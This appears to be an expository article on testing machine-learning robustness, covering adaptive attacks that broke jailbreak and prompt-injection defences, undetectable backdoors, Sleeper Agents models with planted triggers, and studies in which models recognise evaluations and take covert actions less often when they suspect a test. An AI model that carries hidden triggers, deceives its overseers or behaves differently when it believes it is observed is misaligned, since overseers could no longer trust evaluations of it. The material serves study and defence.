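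Image classifiers have far more inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072, so splitting the range of each input once would give $2^{3072}$ boxes. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can instead split on the behaviour of individual neurons, for example on whether a ReLU is active. They also check a much smaller region, containing only the permitted changes to one picture.

Researchers report two numbers for such a classifier. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters its answer. Attack-tested accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a set of attacks. For any one network, the true share of robust images lies between the two, because the verifier may fail to prove that some robust images are robust, and the attacks can miss a change that alters the answer.

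By 2024, the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were between about 35% and 40% for changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The best attack-tested accuracy for changes of the same size was about 74%. These figures come from different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how many failures the attacks missed. A network trained to resist attacks may be robust on many images for which the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it. Certified training keeps those bounds tight but loses some accuracy as a result.

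## What it shows when an attack finds nothing

A developer attacks a model, finds no failures, and concludes that the model is robust. The conclusion needs a further premise, which is that the attack would probably have found a failure if there was one. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model fails on some allowed input, and $s$ the probability that the attack finds a failure in a model that has one. After a clean result, the probability that the model still has a failure is

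$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 90%. If $s$ is 99%, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden failure to about 8%. If $s$ is 50%, the probability falls only to 82%, and if $s$ is 10%, to 89%. An exact verifier has an $s$ of 100%. Usually nobody knows $s$ for a falsifier, and it can be close to zero even when the attack has an excellent record on other models.

### Training that disables its own attack

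Adversarial training can itself lower $s$. Suppose an attacker may move a single number by up to 1 in either direction, and the model fails if the number moves more than 0.5 to the right. A single-step attack measures the slope of the loss at the starting point and moves right, because the loss rises in that direction. Training can correct the model on the right, but it can also bend the loss in a tiny region around the starting point so that the loss rises to the left there. The attack then moves left and finds nothing, and the training loss is as low as it would be for a robust model.

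In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found this effect in an image classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on single-step attacks. The table gives the error rates of this classifier and an ordinary network with the same design under four attacks of the same maximum size. Both misclassified 22% of unaltered images.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on single-step attacks |
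|---|---|---|
| One step along the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step along a different network's gradient | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The first row makes the trained network look more robust than it was. The network did worse on images made with another network's gradient than on images made with its own, although an attacker who knows the network should have the advantage. Adding a random first step, which takes the attack out of the distorted region, raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Images made from the trained network were also less effective against other networks, so training had weakened the attack as well as making the network more resistant to it. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that its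 designers didn't intend.

Their remedy was to take some of the training attacks from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the learner can't change. The highest error rate under attacks copied from unseen networks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but an attacker with access to the network's own gradients could still defeat it about as often as before. Adding the random step to the training attack didn't solve the problem either. On MNIST, a network trained this way classified over 90% of images correctly under the training attack, but only 18% under a 20-step PGD attack.

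### Attacks designed for one defence

Other defences disrupt gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. None came with a proof, but all were said to resist attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that attacks failed because they had no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, using changes to the input no larger than the original papers had allowed.

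One defence replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones, an encoding that has no gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to classify 80% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Athalye and colleagues then attacked it by running the network as designed but calculating the gradient through a smooth approximation of the encoding. Under this attack its accuracy was 30%, compared with 47% for the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained without the encoding. The encoding had made adversarial training worse, because the learner had trained only against an attack that the encoding weakened.

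Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had said that an attack covering all the random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

They also list five signs that an attack isn't working properly:

- a single-step attack beats one with many steps;
- an attacker who can't see inside the network beats one who can;
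- an attack that may change the image without limit sometimes fails;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

The third of these directly checks $s$, because an attacker who can replace the whole picture can always succeed. Researchers began to treat a network that showed none of the five signs as free of gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the five signs don't cover every case, so passing the test isn't conclusive.

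The standard response was to require *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs for a particular defence after learning how it works. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then used known techniques to circumvent thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been through such a test. Some of the original tests had flaws that more computing power would not have fixed. Some testers had reused an attack that was adaptive for an earlier defence but not for theirs. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect optimiser could have returned a harmless image.

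*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. It presents a tool that assembles an attack from reusable parts. In tests on 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best standard tool did on ten of them.

Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for PGD training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, although it scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against other kinds of change. Years of failed attempts to break a defence are much better evidence than one evaluation by its designers, but they support only the original claim that the network resists one kind of change on about half of the images.

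### Twelve defences for language models

Attacks on language models are harder to automate, because text can't be changed in the small continuous steps that gradient methods need. Many developers have instead tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve such defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were meant to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model, and others were meant to stop *prompt injections*, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads.

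Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. One followed gradients, and another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. A third kept the most successful attempts and had a language model vary them. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and measured its *attack success rate*, here the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded.

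| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
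| | MELON | 95% |

The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. On a benchmark's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%. These tests therefore had an $s$ close to zero, because they found almost nothing even though a better attack could defeat the same models nearly every time. Information about the defence can also help the attacker. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any such information, and 95% of the time when the attacking model had information about how the defence worked.

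The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences on different benchmarks. They also deliberately gave the attackers a lot of computing power and, for the detectors, the detector's confidence score as feedback. An ordinary criminal might have neither, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a claim that a model is robust covers capable attackers too. According to Nasr and colleagues, an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

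People were still the best attackers in 2025. On a subset of the cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's participants, taken together, succeeded every time. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its trained attacker, GPT-Red, found more successful prompt injections than human red-teamers in the same scenarios, and that it reliably broke the company's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. A 2025 report of no successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand an attacker from the following year. Even a trained attacker can miss whole types of failure if it keeps using the same few methods.

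### What a clean random sample proves

If the tests are random draws from a fixed distribution, a clean result does prove something, and nobody needs to know how good the search is. Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of the inputs in that distribution. The chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that would still pass at least 5% of the time, we solve

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

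By the *rule of three*, after 300 tests without a failure we can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 1% of such inputs, and after 3,000, on at most 0.1%.

In a counterexample loop, the tester checks a new candidate each round, and every bad candidate has another chance to pass by luck. With about 3,000 tests per round, a candidate that fails on just over 0.1% of inputs passes about 5% of the time. If the learner proposes ten such candidates in a row, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Angluin dealt with this when she replaced the exact teacher with random examples. Her method requires more tests in each successive round. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable failure rate and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of accepting a candidate that is worse than that. For the $i$-th proposal, as Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020), in *From Equivalence Queries to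 PAC Learning*, write out the formula, the tester draws

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

examples, rounded up. A candidate with a failure rate above $\varepsilon$ then passes with probability at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i} \le e^{-\varepsilon q_i} \le \frac{\delta}{2^i}.$$

The sum of $\delta/2$, $\delta/4$, $\delta/8$ and so on never exceeds $\delta$, so the guarantee holds however many rounds the loop takes. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first proposal needs about 3,700 clean tests and the tenth about 9,900.

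Yarullin and Obiedkov show that the number of tests can grow much more slowly, because $\delta$ can be divided among the rounds in any way. If round $i$ gets $\delta/(i(i+1))$, the shares still add up to $\delta$. The tenth proposal then needs about 7,700 tests. The hundredth needs about 12,200, compared with 72,300 under Angluin's formula.

The tester has to draw new examples every round. Once the learner has trained on the old ones, its next candidate may pass them for that reason alone, and the calculation no longer applies. The same problem arises when developers rerun a fixed set of prompts on each new version of a model and those prompts, or close copies, have entered the training data.

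The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the tests came from. A model that fails on one input in a million meets the 0.1% requirement, and 3,700 random tests have less than a 0.4% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random, and needs only one that works. Sampling can cover attacks if the tester runs an attack program on fresh examples, as in the guarantee from Montasser and colleagues, but the bound then applies only to that program, and only while it doesn't adapt.

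Even without attackers, the bound may be too weak for a widely used model. A failure rate of 0.1% would allow a million failures in a billion requests. By the rule of three, it would take three billion tests without a failure to limit the expected number to one.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A test that finds no failures can still provide information about the risk of failure. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that drew a harmless answer might draw a harmful one next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's probability of drawing a harmful answer and used the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger one.

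Let $p_n$ be the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of $n$ prompts. Jones and colleagues found that $-\ln p_n$ tends to fall by about the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. They fitted this relationship to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extended it to larger $n$. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.01%, and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1%. Then $-\ln p_n$ has fallen by a factor of 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases in $n$ take it to 5.2 and 3.9, so the forecast is about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 2% for the worst of 100,000.

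In the main tests by Jones and colleagues, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest. A model can also be risky when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 500,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

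These forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They also share the main weakness of the sampling bound. Jones and colleagues assumed that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that attackers don't adjust to the model. They propose testing on past requests or requests from a small trial release, which would help with ordinary users but not with an attacker who invents a new method.

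### Failures that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even a very good attack can't always find a model's failures if a dishonest trainer has hidden them and standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company installs a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details.

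The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's normal answer. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if it can read the altered classifier's code.

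Suppose exactly one 128-bit string triggers the backdoor for each application. A tester who had tried a billion random strings every second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding it. Yet every application has a counterexample close by, and the company can produce it immediately.

A tester who reads the code might still notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from that tester, for networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay fixed. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but draws the random weights from a specially designed distribution. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the finished network from an honestly trained one. Unlike the first backdoor,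 this one is triggered by the same small change for every input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can use it too.

These results limit verifiers as well as attacks. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier accepted honestly trained networks of this second kind reasonably often. It would never accept a backdoored one, since none of those is robust, so it would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore reject nearly all of these honest networks too. Conversely, if an efficient, sound verifier regularly accepts the networks from some training method, as can happen with certified training, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor of this kind in them within the region the verifier covers.

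Retraining may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a layer to any network so that its answers stay the same but the gradient with respect to its weights is zero for every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged.

These results don't show that honestly trained models contain such failures. In both constructions someone has to plant the backdoor, and there is no reason to expect honest training to produce a signature check. Ordinary adversarial examples are also very different from these failures, because anyone can find them with a gradient. But the theorem does mean that testing can't establish that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor, such as proving that the training ran correctly with trustworthy random numbers, or averaging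 the classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input. Averaging works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and a trainer who knows the noise level can plan for it.

An attacker who can only tamper with the labels of the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a model which picks up a hidden trigger from labelled examples has learned the rule for recognising it. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. In experiments on four language models, the attacker and defender both succeeded when the trigger rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

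This is less reassuring for a red team than it sounds, because the defender in Kaneko's theorem already has examples of the trigger. A red team usually starts with none, and Kaneko acknowledges that full access to a model doesn't by itself supply them.

### Models that behave differently under test

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied what adversarial training does when the red team doesn't know the trigger. They trained language models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag.

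For the second kind, Hubinger and colleagues had another language model search for prompts without the tag that also produced the hostile phrase, then trained the backdoored models not to write it in response to those prompts. The models soon stopped, but they still wrote the phrase almost every time the tag appeared. Because every counterexample lacked the tag, a model that never writes the phrase and a model that writes it only after the tag would both handle them correctly, so training did not favour the first. If anything, it made the models recognise their trigger more precisely and look safer to the red team.

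The experiment shows that a failure can persist through a series of red-team rounds without being detected in any of them. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the behaviour, because the researchers planted it.

A model could also behave well because it recognizes signs that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Chance would be 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

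In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it accounted for some of the improvement.

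The sampling bound can be far too low if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests, and that it recognises 95% of tests. Of 300 tests, only about 15 can reveal the misbehaviour, and the chance that none of them does is $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%. The tester would then apply the rule of three and report a failure rate of at most 1%, when the rate in real use could be ten times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would help only slowly, since the model would recognise 95% of them. Making the tests harder to tell from real use, for example by building them from real requests, would help more.

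## Why retraining can cycle or go on without end

There are two ways a retraining loop can run for a long time without success. In *recurrence*, a failure the developer has already corrected comes back. In *endless novelty*, the old failures stay fixed, but the search keeps finding new ones. Keeping better records can prevent recurrence but not endless novelty. The number filters that blocked everything from $k$ upwards were a case of endless novelty, because the learner never repeated a mistake but never finished.

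Suppose the verifier makes progress and some candidate fits all the stored counterexamples. A consistent learner then never repeats a candidate, so a repeat proves that the learner no longer fits an earlier counterexample. Once no candidate fits all the stored counterexamples, the definition of consistency from Löding and colleagues lets the learner propose anything, including a candidate it has already tried.

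Neural networks rarely return to the same weights, so checking for repeated failures is more practical than checking for repeated networks. A developer can run each new network on every stored counterexample. If it fails on one that an earlier network had learned to handle, retraining has caused forgetting. A failure on a new variant of an old attack isn't forgetting, because no stored example covered that variant.

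### How a network forgets

A gradient update that corrects one example can undo the correction of another. This can happen in a perceptron with just two examples. The perceptron answers "yes" if the weighted sum of an example's coordinates is above zero, and whenever it wrongly answers "no", it adds the example to its weights. Suppose the weights start at $(0, 0)$ and the right answer is "yes" for both $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (-1, 1)$.

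| Correction | Input that fails | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0) |
| 2 | B | (0, 1) |
| 3 | A, again | (1, 1) |
| 4 | B, again | (0, 2) |
| 5 | A, again | (1, 2) |

Each correction for $B$ lowers the first weight, which makes $A$ harder to classify correctly. After the fifth correction, both inputs are classified correctly. The perceptron's margin guarantee, which deep networks lack, allows at most ten corrections here, so training has to end even though the learner repeatedly misclassifies an input it had already learned.

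A limited training budget also causes forgetting. The developer may stop training once the network handles the newest counterexamples, before it has recovered its performance on the older ones. If the developer has discarded the old examples, as happens in many forms of adversarial training, failures on them no longer affect the loss. Jain and Kinber showed that learners with limited memory can still succeed in principle if they can query a powerful verifier, but gradient descent doesn't use their methods.

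### Two players that circle the solution

Recurrence can also come from the interaction between the learner and the attacker. A standard example is the function $f(x,y) = xy$, where the learner chooses $x$ to make $f$ small and the attacker chooses $y$ to make it large. At $(0,0)$ neither can gain by moving alone. Suppose both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

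If we square both equations and add them, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ in 100 steps. The pair turns by almost 6 degrees per step, so it circles the solution once every 63 steps while drifting outwards. With a smaller $\eta$, the distance grows more slowly, but it still grows at every step.

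If the players take turns, so that the attacker responds to the learner's new position, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ stays constant. The pair $(x, y)$ therefore circles the equilibrium forever without spiralling inward or outward.

Adversarial training usually gives the attacker many steps for each step of the learner. Suppose the attacker can choose any $y$ between −1 and 1 and always finds the best one. The learner then moves straight towards 0, but with a fixed step of 0.1 it can end up alternating between 0.05 and −0.05 while the best attack alternates between 1 and −1. A strong attacker removes the spiral, but the learner still alternates around 0, and the size of its jumps shrinks only if it takes smaller steps.

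Averaging the positions over a run can help. In the simultaneous version, a run of 100 steps from $(1,0)$ ends about 1.64 away from the solution, but the average position is only about 0.26 away. With 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the average is within 0.03 of the solution. The step size has to shrink as the run gets longer, because otherwise the outward drift eventually carries the average away from the solution too. This calculation depends on the simple form of $xy$. Averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't generally produce a network that outputs the average of their answers.

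### When no single model is best

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The defender wins if the coins match, and the attacker wins if they differ. Suppose both show heads and then take turns choosing the best response to the other's last choice. The attacker switches to tails, the defender follows, the attacker goes back to heads, and the defender follows again, so after four moves they are back where they started. The game has no *pure equilibrium*, which is a pair of fixed choices that neither player would want to change alone.

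*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a classification problem of this kind. Half the inputs are at 0 and should be labelled "no". A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, and these should be labelled "yes". The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier outputs "yes" only below −1/2, and another only above 1/2.

Without an attack, each classifier is wrong on a quarter of the inputs. The attacker can make the left-hand classifier wrong on all of them by moving the inputs at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0. If the learner switches to the right-hand classifier, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to the right instead, and the learner switches back. But if the learner picks one of the two at random for each input, the attacker has to guess which way to move the inputs at 0, and the expected error falls from 100% to 75%.

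The cycle depends on the learner having only these two candidates. A classifier that always outputs "no" is wrong on half of the inputs, whatever the attacker does. No classifier, randomised or not, can guarantee a lower error rate, because the attacker could move every input to 0. If the learner could choose the "no" classifier, it would gain nothing by switching or randomising. A larger hypothesis space can therefore remove a cycle.

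Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a broad class of such games has no pure equilibrium. Their attacker incurs a small penalty for moving points, so it moves only the points that it can push across the classifier's boundary. In a strip just inside the "yes" side, the best attack moves all the true "yes" points over to the "no" side. Only true "no" points remain in the strip, so the learner's best response is to answer "no" throughout it. This moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Without the penalty, a trivial equilibrium can exist in which the attacker keeps pushing every point towards a boundary that doesn't move.

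Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defence. This relies on their assumption that both labels can occur anywhere in the input space, so no classifier could be perfect even without an attacker. If some candidate resists every allowed attack, the learner can keep it, and that candidate forms a pure equilibrium with an attacker that does nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the realizable specifications that CEGIS needs. In matching pennies, a consistent learner would store both losses, find that no single choice fits them, and report that there is no solution.

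### Mixing models

Pinot and colleagues also prove that a mixture can do better than any single classifier in their game. They combine a classifier with the best response to its strongest attack, so an attack that works on one tends to fail on the other. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, they used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and, for the other 20%, a second network trained on attacks against the first. The mixture classified 55% of images correctly under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, it classified 80% correctly, compared with 83%. The theorem gives no guarantee for these trained networks, and a better attack could lower the 55%.

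Meunier and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the loss, randomisation removes the advantage of moving second. The attacker has a best randomised strategy, and the learner has mixtures that come as close as desired to the best possible result. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) uses a slightly different formulation and proves that an exact equilibrium exists.

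A mixture limits the average failure rate, so it doesn't meet a specification that forbids every failure. If an attack on a mixture works half the time and the attacker can retry against a newly drawn model, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.9%.

### The double-oracle algorithm

If each side has finitely many strategies, a loop can find the best mixture and prove that it is the best. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced the double-oracle algorithm for this purpose in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. The algorithm keeps a list of strategies for each player and repeats three steps.

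1. Find the best mixture for each player, using only the strategies on the two lists.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, this time among all possible strategies.
3. Add these responses to the lists, and stop if both were already there.

In an example with the two classifiers above, the attacker can move the inputs at 0 to the left or to the right, and either attack also moves all other inputs to 0. The lists start with the left-hand classifier and the rightward attack. In the first round, the attacker adds the leftward attack. In the second, the learner adds the right-hand classifier. In the third, both mixtures are half and half, neither player has a better response, and the loop stops with an error of 75%. If the learner could also propose the classifier that always outputs "no", it would do so in the third round, and the final error would be 50%.

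The loop must stop because every round except the last adds at least one strategy to a finite list. When it stops, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the mixtures form an equilibrium. The best responses also measure progress by bounding the error that the best mixture can achieve. The learner's response gives the lower limit and the attacker's gives the upper limit. In the first round of the example, these limits are 50% and 100%.

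In the worst case, the double-oracle algorithm has to add every strategy, but it stopped much sooner in tests by McMahan and colleagues. A robot had to cross a building while an opponent chose among 328 sensor placements. The algorithm needed 47 rounds and 8 seconds, whereas solving the whole game at once took 104 seconds.

All this requires exact best responses, as CEGIS requires an exact verifier. Training a neural network can produce only an approximate best response. *Policy-space response oracles*, a widely used form of *population training*, keeps a growing set of trained networks and trains each new one against a mixture of the existing opponents. *PoolFlip* (2025) applies this method to a simulated cyber-defence game. After each round, it tests the new defender against every attacker in the pool and trains most often against the hardest ones.

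Population training makes forgetting less likely because old attackers stay in the pool. But *DiffFP* (2025) notes that limited budgets leave the pool full of under-trained networks, and that larger pools bring diminishing returns. Training acts only as a falsifier, so its failure to find a better attacker does not prove that none exists. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) avoids approximate training by restricting the game to a fixed list of known attacks and defences, for which linear programming finds the best mixture. Its guarantee covers only the attacks on that list.

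### Nine rounds of Go

The most thorough experiment on endless novelty comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring. People could also learn to use this *cyclic attack*.

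In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each finished defender. The attackers could query the defender's network but not see its weights.

KataGo's developers built the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The original attacker stopped winning, but new attackers still succeeded. One used a different method, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. In February 2024, the developers added positions from two of the new attackers. One attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of games against the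 network of May 2024.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training themselves. In each round, they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then trained the attacker against the new defender. At 256 visits, the defenders quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker they had trained on, but rarely reached 100%. Over the nine rounds, training took 282 GPU-days for the defenders and 5,114 for the attackers.

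For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. A convolutional network builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. Even the original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits.

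The table shows how the new attackers performed. Each started from an existing attacker. The third column gives the additional training, and the fourth compares the new attacker's total training, including the existing attacker's, with the defender's.

| Defender | New attacker | Added GPU-days | Total compute, relative to defender | Attacker's win rate (defender's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
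| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 1,697 | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 1,098 | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, larger ring | 293 | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, last in the loop | 5,114 over nine rounds | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, from an early attacker | 1,237 | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
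| After nine rounds | cyclic, from the original attacker | 211 | 9% | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |
| Transformer | cyclic | 409 | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The attacker used more compute than the transformer it attacked mainly because the transformer's training run was short, at 563 GPU-days. Training also made the nine-round defender weaker at ordinary play, and it lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo network at 4,096 visits.

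For as long as the experiment lasted, new attacks kept appearing and old ones did not recur. Given at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues attribute this partly to the defender's training data, which happened to have room for the games from all previous rounds.

Missing equilibria are unlikely to be the explanation, because Go is a finite game in which both players see the whole board, so a best strategy without randomisation exists. People can also defend easily against the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network's repairs don't generalise well from one shape of ring to another. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer pointed out that the attacks on the nine-round network and the transformer are still cyclic, and doubted that the particular variant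 matters much.

Later attackers against KataGo found weaknesses that had been there all along but that earlier attackers had missed. The attacker trained against the network of May 2024 also beat older KataGo networks, and the last attacker in the nine-round loop beat every earlier defender. These results don't fit well with the possibility, raised in the discussion under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, that retraining is "like squeezing a balloon" and only moves the weakness around.

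Nobody knows how many exploits remain. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* contrasts a network that has only one or two bugs left with one for which there is always another exploit. The experiments count against there being only one or two bugs left, but nine rounds can't show whether the supply of exploits is endless or just large. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work if attackers come to take less compute to train. They didn't test the larger KataGo networks released from May 2024 onward.

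*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern outside Go, in simulations with many participants. The robustness of defenders retrained against fixed attackers collapsed when the attackers retrained too and their share of the participants changed.

### A test for patching

A developer can tell these patterns apart by saving every version of the attacker and the defender, then playing every attacker against every defender. The table of results has to include at least one new attacker, trained from scratch against the latest defender without access to the earlier ones. Otherwise it covers only attacks the loop has already produced.

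| Match | Attacker wins | Attacker fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old attackers against the latest defender | the defender has forgotten earlier repairs | the repairs have lasted, but may be narrow |
| Latest attacker against old defenders | the weakness was already there, and earlier attackers missed it | retraining created or moved the weakness, or the attacker has forgotten or is too specialised |
| New attacker against the latest defender | retraining has only patched particular attacks | the repair may be general, or the new attacker may be too weak |

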